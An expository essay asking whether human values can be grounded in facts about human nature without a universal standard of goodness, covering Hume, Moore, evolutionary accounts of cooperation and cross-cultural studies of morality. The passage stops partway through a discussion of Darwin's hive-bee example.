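# Whether human values can be grounded in facts about human nature if there is no universal standard of goodness

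## The question and its terms

Many philosophers hold that nothing is good or bad from the point of view of the universe, and that human values reflect the kind of evolved, social animal humans are. If they are right, there is still a question about whether facts about human nature can support those values or only explain how humans came to have them. This question belongs to metaethics, the branch of philosophy concerned with what claims about value mean and what, if anything, makes them true. Aristotle argued from what he took to be the characteristic activity of human beings, the use of reason, to an account of the good human life, and philosophers still disagree about whether an argument of that kind can work.

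Hardly anyone disputes that parents should protect their children, which makes this value a convenient test case. Human infants badly need protection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Nature*, a newborn's brain is less than 30% of its adult size and keeps growing at the fetal rate for a year after birth, and anthropologists estimate that this kind of helplessness goes back to *Homo erectus*, 1.5 million years ago. If humans are animals whose young die without care and whose adults tend to give it, how, if at all, does that fact support the claim that parents *should* give it?

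A fact about human nature might cause the belief that parents should protect their children. People would then hold the belief because they descend from ancestors whose children survived, and a biologist could explain it without taking a view on whether it is correct. The fact might instead justify the belief, by giving someone a good reason to accept it. Or it might make the belief true, so that the rightness of protecting children consists in that fact about what humans are like.

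What causes a belief, what justifies it and what makes it true can be three different things. For example, a father believes that his daughter has a fever because her school phoned to tell him. He then takes her temperature, and the reading of 39 degrees justifies his belief. Her actual body temperature, not the call or the reading, makes the belief true. Words like "basis", "foundation" and "grounding" can refer to any of these three relations, which makes it easy to show what caused a belief and then wrongly claim to have justified it.

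Human nature can cause our values without justifying them, since false beliefs and ugly preferences have causes too. The most ambitious claim is that human nature makes values true, and a thought experiment shows how much this commits someone to. Sea turtles bury their eggs and swim away. If turtles could think about ethics, would it be true of them that parents should protect their children? Someone who holds that human nature makes the human version true can answer no, because turtles are a different sort of animal. Someone who thinks that early death is bad wherever it happens will answer that turtles should also stay with their young, and that their nature only makes this hard.

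### A standard for every possible agent

The turtle case depends on whether there is a universal standard of goodness, one that would make things good or bad for every possible agent, whatever that agent is like or cares about. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume set out what someone who believes in something like this would have to show. His opponents held that right and wrong were eternal laws, binding on every rational mind. He first asked them to identify the relation that right and wrong consist in. It would have to hold only between the acts of a mind and objects outside it, since otherwise stones and trees could be guilty too. He then asked them to prove that recognising this relation would move every well-disposed mind, however greatly minds differ. He thought they could do neither. People learn only from experience how one thing influences another, and their experience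 does not cover all possible minds.

The demand about motivation seems stronger than it needs to be. A standard might apply to an agent without motivating them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Non-Naturalism* notes that some people appear to make sound moral judgements and remain unmoved by them, so a believer in objective value can deny that moral truths must motivate whoever sees them. Michael Smith's more modest requirement is harder to dismiss. He holds that someone who judges an action to be morally required will have some motivation to do it, unless they are practically irrational. A believer in a universal standard must then explain why indifference to it would be irrational, for a turtle or for anyone else.

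Stance-independence is a related idea that people often run together with universality. A claim is stance-independent if it is true regardless of what anyone values, now or after reflection. The weight of a banknote is stance-independent; its purchasing power is not. The words "after reflection" matter, because a theory on which the good is whatever people would value after long thought still makes goodness depend on their valuing. Value realism is the view that some truths about value are stance-independent. (Sharon Street's argument that evolution gives realists a reason to distrust their own values is the best-known challenge to it.)

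Stance-independence and universality do not imply each other. A diet without vitamin C harms humans whatever they think about it, but it does not harm dogs, which make their own. If this is a truth about value, it is stance-independent but applies only to some kinds of animal. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard, working in the tradition of Kant, holds that a human being cannot act without taking a stand on whether a desire provides a reason to act. If every possible agent had to take such a stand, and doing so involved holding particular values, those values would be universal but would still depend on what agents value. So someone can reject a universal standard and still believe in stance-independent facts about what is good for humans. Much of the dispute about human nature concerns whether that position is stable.

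### Good, good for someone, good of its kind

The answer depends heavily on which sense of "good" is meant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Theory* distinguishes several. "It is good that you came" calls something good without qualification, or good *simpliciter*. "She is good for him" is about someone's welfare. "That is a good knife" rates a thing as a member of its kind. Something can easily be good in one of these senses and not in another. Jack may be a good thief, which is good for him and bad for the people he robs, but this leaves open whether it is good *simpliciter* that he is so skilled.

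Protection is plainly good for a child, and it is nearly as plain that a good parent protects, given what people want from parents. The claim that children's survival is good, full stop, is harder to explain. On one account, what is good for Jack is what is good from Jack's point of view, and what is good, full stop, is what is good from the point of view of the universe. But it is hard to say what a point of view could be if both Jack and the universe can have one. On another account, the good is the sum of what is good for everybody. But things can also be good or bad for a tan line, and no one proposes to include tan lines in the sum, so one must first decide whose good counts.

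Some philosophers have concluded that it is a mistake to call anything "good, full stop". Peter Geach argued that such claims are short for claims about what is good of its kind, and Judith Jarvis Thomson argued that they are short for claims about what is good *for* someone or something. Neither proposal clearly rules out unqualified goodness. States of affairs may themselves be a kind, in which case "it is good that children survive" means that their survival is a good state of affairs, and the same dispute arises about what it is for a state of affairs to be good. Paul Ziff and Stephen Finlay argue that all goodness is relative to ends. On their view, a good knife serves the ends people usually have for knives, and an apparently unqualified "good" is relative to an unstated end. J. L. Mackie also thought that goodness is relative in this way, but he accepted that people do use "good" in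 a non-relative sense and concluded that they are mistaken when they do.

Denying a universal standard threatens the idea that anything is "good, full stop", but it threatens "good for" and "good of its kind" much less. This is why many have seen human-centred goodness, meaning goodness defined by the needs, way of life or attitudes of human beings, as a promising alternative. The worry is that this kind of goodness will be too weak to give people reasons to act. Jack really is a good thief by the standards of thieves, for example, but this gives nobody a reason to steal.

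### From "is" to "ought"

The best-known obstacle to building values out of facts is a single paragraph of Hume's. He had noticed that writers on morality begin with ordinary statements about God or human affairs, joined by "is", and then slide without comment into statements joined by "ought". Since "ought" expresses a new relation, he wrote, they needed to explain how it could follow from statements that lack it. Applied to human nature, the modern version of the argument goes like this:

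1. The conclusion of a valid argument contains nothing of substance that the premises lack.
2. Statements about human nature describe what humans are like and how they came to be so. None of them contains an "ought".
3. "Parents ought to protect their children" contains one.
4. So no collection of statements about human nature, however long, entails that parents ought to protect their children.

The phrase "of substance" excludes trivial inferences. "The Sun is yellow" logically entails "either the Sun is yellow or murder is wrong", but that conclusion gives no moral guidance. Scholars disagree about whether Hume thought the gap between "is" and "ought" could not be bridged or only wanted authors to explain how they got from one to the other.

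In the pages before his famous paragraph on "is" and "ought", Hume explains morality almost entirely by human nature. He argued that a sapling that overtops and kills its parent oak stands in the same relation to it as a parricide does to his father. Since nobody blames the sapling, the wrongness of parricide cannot lie in that relation. He also argued that people who examine a murder find its viciousness in their own feeling of disapproval, which arises "from the constitution of your nature", and not as a further fact among the motives and actions. He compared vice and virtue to colours and sounds, which the science of his day located in the mind of the perceiver, and thought that this discovery did no harm to conduct: "Nothing can be more real, or concern us more, than our own sentiments". On this view, facts about human nature certainly cause moral judgements. Read literally, Hume also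 says that these judgements report the speaker's own feelings, in which case facts about those feelings make them true. The gap between "is" and "ought" is compatible with all of this. It rules out one way of grounding values, which is to deduce people's duties from facts about human nature.

The main reply to the argument is that "ought" conclusions do follow once someone supplies an aim. For example, small children die if nobody protects them, and this mother wants her child to live, so she ought to protect it. Here "ought" means only that protecting the child is necessary for her aim, and whether it is necessary is a question of fact. A strict follower of Hume can object that the inference relies on the unstated premise that people ought to take the means to their ends. The objection may be right, but it matters little because few people would reject that premise.

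The more serious limit is that the same reasoning works for any aim. A poisoner who finds his victim still breathing can correctly say, in this sense of "ought", that he ought to have used more poison. The reply supports conclusions about means but not about which ends to have. Human nature can supply ends that nearly everyone has, and Philippa Foot pointed out that some things, such as the use of one's hands and eyes, serve so many ends that only a person with no wants could do without them. Such common ends give most parents a reason to protect their children, but a father who does not care whether his child lives has no such reason unless protecting the child serves something else he wants.

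Alasdair MacIntyre offered a different sort of counterexample. If a watch keeps poor time and is too heavy to carry comfortably, it follows that it is a bad watch. The inference looks sound, and it does not depend on what the wearer wants. It works because watches have a purpose, so anyone who knows what a watch is also knows what a good one would be like. Much therefore depends on whether "human being" is a word like "watch". If it is, facts about a person would settle how good a human being they are.

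### The open question

A logical gap between two sentences does not show that two different facts lie behind them. So someone might try to close the gap by definition. "Good", on this proposal, simply means "what human beings by nature approve of", and nothing is missing between "humans by nature approve of protecting children" and "protecting children is good". G. E. Moore argued in *Principia Ethica* (1903) that every definition of this sort fails. His open-question argument, with its steps spelled out, is this:

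1. Take any definition of "good" as N, where N is some natural property, such as being what humans by nature approve of.
2. If "good" meant N, nobody who understood the words could sensibly wonder, "I know this is N, but is it good?", any more than "I know he is a bachelor, but is he unmarried?"
3. Whatever N anyone proposes, people can sensibly wonder this.
4. So "good" does not mean N.
5. So goodness is not the property N.

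Moore tried the test on a fairly sophisticated definition, that the good is what we desire to desire, and found that he could still ask whether it was good to desire to desire a given thing. He concluded that goodness is simple and indefinable, as he thought yellow was. Shackel (2021) reads the full argument as a process of elimination: "good" names something complex, means nothing, or names something simple, and Moore uses the open question to rule out the first two.

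Moore's argument also applies outside the human sciences. "What God commands" fails the test as surely as "what humans approve of", so his target was any attempt to reduce goodness to something else. He called this mistake the naturalistic fallacy, a label now also used for other things. PhilPapers' *the naturalistic fallacy* lists three uses: defining moral concepts in non-moral terms, identifying moral properties with non-moral ones, and deriving an "ought" from an "is". It adds that Moore did not sharply distinguish concepts from properties, and the best-known reply to him relies on that distinction.

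Two terms can name the same property without having the same meaning, so the last step of Moore's argument does not follow from the one before. English speakers in 1600 were competent with the word "water" but knew nothing of hydrogen. If someone had told them that the stuff in a jug was H2O, they could sensibly have wondered whether it was water. The question was open even though water is H2O, as chemists later found out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* accordingly separates naturalism about moral properties from the claim that moral statements are synonymous with scientific ones. Goodness might likewise turn out to be some fact about human needs, even though the meaning of "good" does not reveal this.

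Premise 3 also has problems. A philosopher who believes that "good" means N will deny that the question is open, so insisting that it is open begs the question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on non-naturalism explains that Moore's defenders do better to start from the weaker observation that the question *seems* open to competent speakers, and then argue that the best explanation is that it really is. But there are other explanations. People may know the meaning of "good" without being able to state it, just as they follow grammatical rules they would not recognise if a linguist read them out. Or, as non-cognitivists hold, calling a thing good may express approval of it instead of describing it. A person can then admit that something is pleasant, natural or typical of the species and still not have decided whether to approve of it.

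The water reply shows that goodness *could* be a fact about human beings, but not that it is. Chemists could examine samples of water from rivers and jugs and look for what they had in common. It is much less clear what determines which property "good" names. The thinking turtles might use a word just as humans use "good", to guide choices and to praise and blame, but their use of it might follow different facts, about turtles. If each species' word names the property behind that species' usage, then a human who calls protecting children good and a turtle who denies it are talking about different things rather than disagreeing. Philosophers call this problem Moral Twin Earth, and many think it refutes theories that treat "good" like "water", because the two speakers seem to disagree about how to live. The result is less troubling for someone who has already given up on a universal standard.

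The part of Moore's argument that survives probably concerns action more than definitions. McPherson (2015), in *Open question argument*, reports that the argument's most influential defences appeal to how hard it is for naturalists to explain the practical role of ethical concepts in deliberation. Someone who learns that goodness is a certain fact about the human species may still ask why that fact should determine what to do, whereas someone who learns that water is H2O has no further question about whether H2O is water.

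### Human nature after Darwin

Both arguments assume that there are facts about human nature. Before Darwin, the phrase "human nature" combined several claims, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on human nature lists five. Human nature was whatever in humans did not come from deliberate human action. It was also the inner blueprint that makes a human being develop as it does, as an acorn develops into an oak. It was the mature form to which the blueprint leads, and that form was also the standard a human being ought to reach. Finally, it was the set of features that makes an organism human. Aristotle thought that natural things have ends, so for him the blueprint, the mature form and the standard belonged together, and the human good was already part of human nature.

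In "On Human Nature" (1986), the philosopher of biology David Hull argued that evolution leaves no room for human nature in the sense of a shared essence, a set of features that all and only humans have and that makes them human. Species evolve because their members vary, and mutation and recombination keep producing new variation. Even if every human and no other animal had a certain trait at some moment, this would be a temporary accident, and Hull thought such accidents rare. People without legs and people who never acquire language are still human because of their ancestry. A creature on a distant planet with no ancestors on Earth would not belong to *Homo sapiens*, however closely it resembled a human, whereas any atom with 79 protons is gold, regardless of where or when it exists.

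On this picture, variation is normal within a species. Elliott Sober contrasted this with Aristotle's model, in which each kind has a natural state and individuals depart from it because something has interfered. There is no such state in evolutionary biology, so it gives no basis for treating people who lack a common trait as defective humans. Hull also rejected a weaker proposal, that an animal is human if it has *enough* of a cluster of typical traits. He pointed out that taxonomists who go by shared traits alone can divide organisms into species in indefinitely many ways. He doubted that the search for an essence was useful, and suggested that philosophers would do better to explain why people must all be essentially the same to have human rights.

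Hull's side has largely prevailed on essences. Wilson, Barker and Brigandt's *When Traditional Essentialism Fails* describes a near consensus in the philosophy of biology that traditional essentialism about species is mistaken. Devitt (2023) is among the dissenters, defending essences that are partly intrinsic, lying partly in the organisms themselves and partly in their ancestry.

Machery (2008), in *A Plea for Human Nature*, accepted Hull's conclusion about essences but denied that it rules out human nature. He defined human nature more thinly, as the set of properties that humans tend to have as a result of the evolution of their species. His model is the bird guide, which describes what robins are usually like without defining what it is to be a robin. Examples of such human traits include walking on two legs, the capacity to speak, fear at unexpected noises and, Machery suggests, the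 investment of both parents in their children. These traits need not be universal or unique to humans, and they can change over time. They need not be adaptations either, since a trait can also become common by chance or as a by-product of selection on something else. Aristotle held that humans are alike in many ways because they share a nature, whereas Machery uses "human nature" only to describe the similarities that result from human evolution.

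One objection to Machery's account is that it describes human nature in name only, because it neither defines humans nor describes a normal one. Machery answers that it still serves some of the purposes of older ideas of human nature. Putting a trait on the list means claiming that evolution explains why it is common, which rules out the explanation that people have it purely through upbringing. Another objection is that the list will include everything. Humans could not believe that water is wet if they had not evolved a sense of touch, so evolution seems to contribute to that belief too. Machery replies that the belief has no evolutionary history of its own, whereas human shame is probably a modified version of an emotion in the common ancestors of humans and the great apes.

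That last distinction is hard to apply. Much of what is typical of humans develops through learning, in surroundings that earlier generations built, and critics doubt that anyone can cleanly separate what evolution explains from what social learning explains. The debate has nonetheless kept to the terms that Hull and Machery set. Goodrich, reviewing the essay collection *Why We Disagree About Human Nature*, finds that nearly all its contributors start from Hull, Machery or both, including Machery himself, who defends and modifies his account. To allow for the critics' objection, human nature could be defined as the traits that most humans, though not necessarily all, share because of both how the species evolved and how its members develop.

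Machery acknowledges that human nature in his sense is not normative, and that there is nothing wrong with lacking the properties that belong to it. A mother who feels no urge to protect her child differs from most mothers, but the bird-guide notion gives no grounds for saying more than that. It is equally neutral about the traits that people do share. Machery's examples of what could belong to human nature include both parental care and bias against outsiders. If being common and evolved made parental care good, it would make the bias good too. Machery's notion fits what biologists know about species better than Aristotle's does, but it lacks the standard that was built into Aristotle's.

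An argument from human nature to value therefore has to add something to the list of common traits, and there are three main proposals about what to add. Philippa Foot and other followers of Aristotle add the idea that living things, including humans, can live well or badly as members of their species. Others start from how much humans depend on one another and treat moral rules as the rules that make cooperation work among them. The third proposal, based on reflective endorsement, is that the good for people is what they would still value after learning the facts and making their values consistent.

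## How evolution and social life shaped what humans value

All three proposals start from some causal account of how humans came to value what they do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology* describes biologists who ask how morality evolved as trying to explain facts about people, such as that they feel guilt, resent cheats and judge how others ought to act.

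Natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, yet few people care much about how many descendants they will have. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) uses an idea from the psychologist Donald Campbell to explain how selection could still produce values. An animal that spits out bitter berries avoids most poisonous ones, so its sense of taste prevents a mistake that would otherwise be eliminated only when the animals making it died. Campbell called such a mechanism a vicarious selector, because it stands in for natural selection. According to Heylighen, organisms have many vicarious selectors, arranged in layers, and no single score combines them all. For example, pain makes an animal pull back from a thorn bush, while an animal that can imagine the pain walks around the bush.

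This would explain how people can care about sweetness, or their children, for their own sake rather than as a means to having descendants. It also allows for mistakes, since some sweet fruit is poisonous. But Heylighen's argument is conceptual, and it is hard to think of an observation that would count against such a general argument. Evidence can bear on more specific claims about which stand-ins humans have and why some involve caring about other people.

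### Helping relatives

On the face of it, natural selection should eliminate helpfulness. In *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation*, Nowak describes the problem using cooperators, who each give up an amount of fitness *c* so that someone else gains *b*, and defectors, who give up nothing and help nobody. Fitness is roughly the number of surviving offspring. Suppose that *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, and that a group of 11 contains 6 cooperators, each of whom helps another member at random. A cooperator can expect 3 × 5/10 − 1 = 0.5, and a defector 3 × 6/10 = 1.8. Defectors do better whatever the mix, so they spread until everyone defects and gets 0, although everyone would get 2 if all of them cooperated.

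Relatives are different because they tend to carry copies of the same genes. In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton showed that a gene for helping relatives can spread when

*rb* > *c*

Here *r* is relatedness, roughly the chance that the relative shares a given gene with the helper through recent common ancestry. It is 0.5 for full siblings and 0.125 for first cousins. With the same costs and benefits as before, helping a sibling passes the test because 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, which is more than 1, but helping a cousin fails because 0.125 × 3 = 0.375. The benefit to a cousin would have to be more than eight times the cost. J. B. S. Haldane's joke that he would jump into a river to save two brothers or eight cousins is based on this arithmetic. Parents and children also have an *r* of 0.5, and a baby gains far more from a meal than its mother loses by providing it.

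Kin selection can work without anyone calculating genetic relatedness (*r*), because evolution produces a tendency to care about individuals who show the usual signs of kinship, such as having grown up in the same household. The same tendency can lead people to love adopted children. Kin selection is the best supported of the mechanisms discussed here, because biologists have used it to explain costly helping in many species. It explains why people care especially about close family, but it does less to explain why many societies expect people to help distant cousins, for whom *r* is tiny.

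The step from caring about relatives to judging that one *ought* to help them is also less secure. The psychologists Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban argued this in a comment published with Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse's *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019). They cite an experiment in which people said they would be more willing to kill one sibling to save five siblings than to kill one stranger to save five strangers, yet they judged the two killings equally wrong. Kin selection might explain the difference in willingness, but then something else has to explain the moral judgement.

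### Returning favours

People also help those who are not related to them. Robert Trivers proposed in 1971 that this can evolve if the favour is likely to come back. Suppose two people keep meeting, and after each meeting the chance that they will meet again is *w*. One of them plays tit for tat, which means helping the first time and then copying whatever the other did last. The other can help every time or never:

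- Someone who always helps gains *b* − *c* at each meeting. The expected number of meetings is 1/(1 − *w*), so the total is (*b* − *c*)/(1 − *w*).
- Someone who never helps gains *b* at the first meeting and nothing afterwards.

Helping does better than refusing when (*b* − *c*)/(1 − *w*) > *b*, which simplifies to *w* > *c*/*b*. With a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, the chance of meeting again, *w*, must exceed one third. If it is one half, helping yields 4 and refusing yields 3. If it is one fifth, helping yields 2.5, while refusing still yields 3.

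Reciprocity would explain why people value gratitude and trustworthiness, and why they feel guilty about unreturned favours. It would also explain revenge, which Curry and colleagues count as a form of reciprocity. The mathematics is sound, but it shows only that reciprocity can persist once it is common. In a population where nobody returns favours, a lone tit-for-tat player loses *c* to each new partner. Biologists have found few clear cases of strict tit for tat in other animals. Humans plainly return favours, but it is less clear whether they evolved special emotions for it or are just clever enough to see the advantage.

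A favour can also be repaid by someone who only heard about it. Nowak calls this indirect reciprocity and gives a similar condition for it: the chance of knowing another person's reputation must exceed *c*/*b*. People then have a reason to care what others think of them even when they never meet the same partner twice.

### Choosing partners

Tit for tat applies to people who are stuck with each other, but people can often leave a bad partner for a better one. Suppose two hunters together bring in 10 units of meat, and one tries to keep 8. If the other could get 4 by hunting with someone else, he will leave, and the greedy hunter will have only what he can catch alone. Even a hunter who cared only about meat would therefore do better to share equally. This works if people have alternatives, can switch easily and can tell fair partners from unfair ones.

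Partner choice plausibly explains why people value fairness and a reputation for it, but only a limited kind of fairness. The same reasoning implies that a hunter whose partner has nowhere else to go can keep the 8. Similarly, Curry and colleagues note that one solution to bargaining is to divide a resource in proportion to each side's power, which gives equal shares only when the sides are equally powerful. Partner choice does not explain any belief that the strong should share equally with the weak.

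The developmental psychologist Michael Tomasello puts more weight on interdependence. He argues that early humans came to rely on foraging together several hundred thousand years ago, so each had a stake in the others' survival. The condition for helping then resembles Hamilton's rule, with the stake *s* in place of relatedness: *sb* > *c*. If a hunter expects to recover more than a third of whatever his partner gains, he can expect to benefit from giving up 1 to give his partner 3, even if they are unrelated and the partner never returns the favour. On Tomasello's account, this concern later spread from partners to the whole cultural group, which would explain loyalty to the group and its customs.

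Experiments with children give the theory some support. Katharina Hamann, Tomasello and colleagues reported in 2011 that three-year-olds who had worked together for a reward were more likely to even out an unequal split than those who had just found the reward. Chimpanzees showed no such difference. The theory predicts both results, although three-year-olds have also heard a good deal from adults about sharing. The dates and order of the steps are conjecture, because food sharing among early humans left few traces.

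### Norms and punishment

People who take without giving are harder to deal with in a large group, because refusing to cooperate with them often means refusing to cooperate with everyone. Economists study this with the public goods game, which Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2005) describe in *"Economic man" in cross-cultural perspective*. In one version, four players can each put money into a common fund. The experimenter adds 50% and divides the total equally. Each coin a player puts in returns 1.5/4 = 0.375 of a coin to that player, so each player does best by contributing nothing, although all gain if all contribute. Students who play once contribute 40–60% of their money on average. When the same students play repeatedly, contributions fall towards zero.

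Punishment can prevent the decline. Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter found that contributions stay high when players can pay to fine each other. A player gains 0.625 of a coin by keeping one back, so contributing is worthwhile if the expected fine for keeping it is larger than that. People who feel ashamed of breaking rules, or who want to follow them anyway, will avoid a lot of punishment in such a group.

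Punishing is also a burden, and everyone would prefer that somebody else bear it. The economist Herbert Gintis, in another comment on the study by Curry and colleagues, suggests that weapons helped solve this problem. In his account, once early humans had weapons for hunting, any man could kill any other in his sleep. This made it easy for a group to punish its members and ended the rule of the strongest, so leaders had to persuade. Experiments have firmly established that people will pay to punish others, but the story about weapons is conjecture.

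Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson showed in a 1992 model that punishment can stabilise almost any behaviour, including behaviour that benefits nobody. Punishment therefore explains why humans have norms much better than it explains why they have the particular norms they do. Smith and Kurzban cite the ban on selling one's own kidneys as a harmful norm, since it prevents exchanges that both sides want. Supporters of the ban will dispute that it is harmful, but a norm can clearly survive without helping anyone to cooperate.

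### Genes and culture together

Culture can also change which genes are advantageous. Most mammals lose the ability to digest milk sugar after weaning, but genetic variants that preserve this ability have become common in several populations with a long history of dairy farming. Geneticists have found signs of strong recent selection for these variants. A cultural practice can have this kind of effect only if it lasts for many generations and people differ genetically in how well they do under it.

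The same may have happened with norms. If groups punished rule-breakers for thousands of generations, people who learned rules easily and felt shame at breaking them would have left more descendants. Those descendants could then have lived by more demanding rules, which would have favoured learning and shame further. Gintis applies the idea to politics. Humans make and change the rules of their societies, and he thinks this favoured people who could communicate and persuade.

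The evidence for milk is about as good as evidence in human evolution gets. For shame or the learning of norms, nobody has identified genes with a comparable history, so the case relies on models and on how plausible the story is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the ability to make moral judgements could be a by-product of general intelligence rather than an adaptation, and even if it is an adaptation, the content of particular judgements could come from reasoning, as the content of physics seems to.

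### What people praise in 60 societies, and in 256

If these mechanisms operated on all human populations, people everywhere should approve of the behaviour that the mechanisms favour. Curry and colleagues tested this for seven kinds of behaviour that they regard as solutions to recurring problems of cooperation. They collected 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and norms in 60 societies, a standard sample from six regions of the world. The paragraphs came from the Human Relations Area Files, an archive of accounts by anthropologists and other observers. Two of the researchers coded whether each paragraph presented any of the seven behaviours as morally good or bad. A third coder, who did not know the hypothesis, then coded the 1,426 paragraphs that the first two had found relevant.

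Of the 962 observations, 961 were positive. The exception came from Chuuk, in Micronesia, where one source reported that people admire open theft because it shows that the thief is not intimidated. Seven other paragraphs about Chuuk recorded approval of respecting property. The researchers found no society in which people generally thought any of the seven behaviours bad.

In *Moral universals*, Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024) extended the survey to 256 societies. They listed words for each behaviour, such as "alliance" for helping one's group and "give-and-take" for reciprocity, and used a computer to count them in 9,653 paragraphs about ethics. The table gives the percentage of societies in which each method found the value.

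| Behaviour | 60 societies, coded by hand | The same 60, word count | 196 other societies, word count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping family | 78 | 88 | 78 |
| Helping one's group | 73 | 95 | 88 |
| Reciprocating | 72 | 88 | 69 |
| Being brave (the word count adds generosity) | 53 | 92 | 78 |
| Respecting superiors | 58 | 92 | 81 |
| Dividing disputed resources | 15 | 58 | 43 |
| Respecting property | 90 | 85 | 76 |

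The hand-coded figures probably underestimate how common these values are. Ethnographers did not set out to record all seven, and societies with more paragraphs in the archive tended to show more of them. The figure for dividing resources is low partly because sharing counted only if it settled or prevented a dispute, so praise for generosity in general did not count.

The near-unanimous approval is weaker evidence than it looks. Coders could count the mere mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" as approval, and English words like "loyalty" already imply some praise, so some of the agreement may come from the ethnographers' vocabulary. The codebook also described respect for property as not stealing "from your group at least", so a society that honours raids on its neighbours can still count as respecting property.

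The word counts have worse problems. For the original 60 societies, the program matched the hand coding about 80% of the time. But relevant paragraphs were rare, so most of its positive results were wrong. Human coders had found family values in 138 of 2,436 paragraphs. The program flagged 579, and only 110 of those were correct. It also gives the same score to a passage that praises helping one's family as to one that condemns it. The larger study therefore cannot confirm that people everywhere approve of the seven behaviours, but it does suggest that the original 60 societies were not unusual in how often these subjects come up.

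When Alfano and colleagues read some of the paragraphs themselves, they found apparent counterexamples. According to one ethnographer, the !Kung San of southern Africa attach no value to fighting, and their heroes are healers. One source on the Navajo reported that every debt must be repaid, while another reported that there is no moral obligation to reciprocate. If two observers of the same people can disagree this much, a single report is weak evidence about what a society values.

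Neither study measured how strongly people hold these values or which they put first when values conflict. Curry and colleagues had the impression that family came before the group in some societies and after it in others. Such priorities matter for anyone who hopes to base ethics on shared human values, because two people can both value family and honesty and still disagree about whether to report a brother to the police.

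### Dividing money in 15 societies

Experiments avoid some of these problems because they record what people do. In the ultimatum game, one player receives a sum of money and offers part of it to another, who can accept or refuse. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything. University students offer 40–45% on average, and they refuse offers of 20% about half the time. If players cared only about money, they would accept any offer above zero, and proposers who expected this would offer as little as possible.

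Henrich and colleagues tested whether this was true of people in general or only of students. Twelve field researchers ran the game with 564 pairs of people in 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. Players were anonymous to each other, played once, and usually divided a sum worth at least a day's local wage. Average offers ranged from about a quarter of the money, among the Quichua of Ecuador and the Machiguenga of Peru, to 57% in the Indonesian village of Lamalera.

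Refusals varied as much. More than three quarters of Machiguenga offers were below 30%, yet only one of 21 people refused. The Hadza of Tanzania refused 9 of the 21 offers worth 20% or less. The Au and the Gnau of Papua New Guinea refused offers of more than half about as often as lower ones. This makes more sense in a society where accepting a large gift creates a debt.

No society behaved as the selfish model predicts. Some proposers might have made high offers only because they feared refusal, so the researchers estimated the offer that would have earned proposers the most in each group where refusals occurred. Average offers were higher than this in every such group, although proposers who disliked risk might still have had selfish reasons for offering more. The results refute the claim that humans everywhere care only about their own gain, but they do not support the idea that humans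 share one standard of fair division.

Part of the variation was related to how people lived. Offers were higher in societies that bought and sold more in markets and in those where people gained more from cooperating outside the household. Individual differences in age, sex and wealth did not consistently predict how people played. The correlations across societies are suggestive at best, because the study covered only 15 societies, some represented by ten pairs, and relied on the researchers' own rankings. In *Market exposure and human morality*, Enke later found a similar pattern in the folklore of 943 pre-industrial groups, where trade and money were associated with stories about trust and with universalist moral values. He calls his evidence that markets helped cause this pattern tentative.

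The two kinds of study are compatible. People in every society might praise fairness and still disagree about what is fair, or about whether an anonymous gift of money calls for it. Smith and Kurzban cite an experiment in which even the players disagreed. The first player, who did three times as much work as the second, thought it fairer to divide the earnings by work done, while the second thought it fairer to divide them equally.

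### Explanations that are easy to invent

Evolutionary psychologists often start with something people do and look for a way it could have helped their ancestors. With some ingenuity, they can nearly always find one. Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin made this complaint about evolutionary biology in 1979, and critics still call such explanations "just-so stories", after Rudyard Kipling's tales of how animals got their features. Little evidence of our ancestors' social lives remains, so a wrong explanation can survive for a long time.

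Sexual morality shows how serious the problem is. The psychologist Paul Bloom, also commenting on Curry and colleagues, says that people in every culture moralise sex, even when it does not seem to affect cooperation. He thinks this is largely an accident because disgust that evolved for other purposes gets attached to sexual behaviour. Other psychologists think it reflects beliefs about harm. Fitouchi, Andre and Baumard argue that condemning harmless pleasures serves cooperation after all. All of them can cite the same prohibitions, so the prohibitions alone are not enough to tell who is right.

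Bloom also asks what would falsify the theory that morality consists of solutions to problems of cooperation. He mentions utilitarians who deny that kinship has special moral weight and anarchists who reject deference to superiors. Curry and colleagues reply that such people are outliers, and that they would have reported societies with these views if they had found any. This is a fair reply about their survey, but their theory also allows people to condemn one form of cooperation when it interferes with a larger one, which makes apparent counterexamples easy to explain away.

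Some evolutionary explanations make predictions that could easily have been wrong. Debra Lieberman, John Tooby and Leda Cosmides reasoned that if the aversion to sex between siblings evolved to prevent inbreeding, it should depend on a cue available to people's ancestors, such as growing up together. In a 2003 study, they found that people who had lived longer with a sibling of the opposite sex judged sibling incest between other people to be more wrong, whether or not their own sibling was a genetic relative. If people simply learned the rule against incest from their society, there would be no obvious reason to expect this. Researchers have tested few evolutionary explanations of fairness or loyalty this specifically.

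Even a complete and well-tested explanation of this kind would give only the causes of people's values. It would not justify them, since revenge may have spread in the same way as parental care, and it would not be enough to discredit them either. The ability to count presumably evolved too, but that is no reason to doubt that two is more than one. Counting correctly, however, helped our ancestors survive. It is much less clear whether having correct values did, as Darwin's remark about the duties that bees would recognise suggests. An evolutionary origin casts doubt on values only if being right about them did not help in this way.

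## The argument that evolved values do not track a universal standard

In *The Descent of Man*, Darwin argued that any animal with strong social instincts would acquire a conscience once it became about as intelligent as humans, but he did not expect that conscience to be the same as ours. If people grew up under exactly the same conditions as hive-bees, he wrote, unmarried women would think it "a sacred duty to kill their brothers", as worker bees do. Mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would think of interfering.

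Darwin's theory of conscience explains how an intelligent bee could feel guilty about sparing her brother. He thought social instincts are always present, whereas impulses such as hunger are strong for a while and then leave only a faint memory. An animal that can look back on its actions will therefore regret following a passing impulse against a social instinct. A human might regret abandoning a brother, and the bee might regret letting hers live out of momentary pity.

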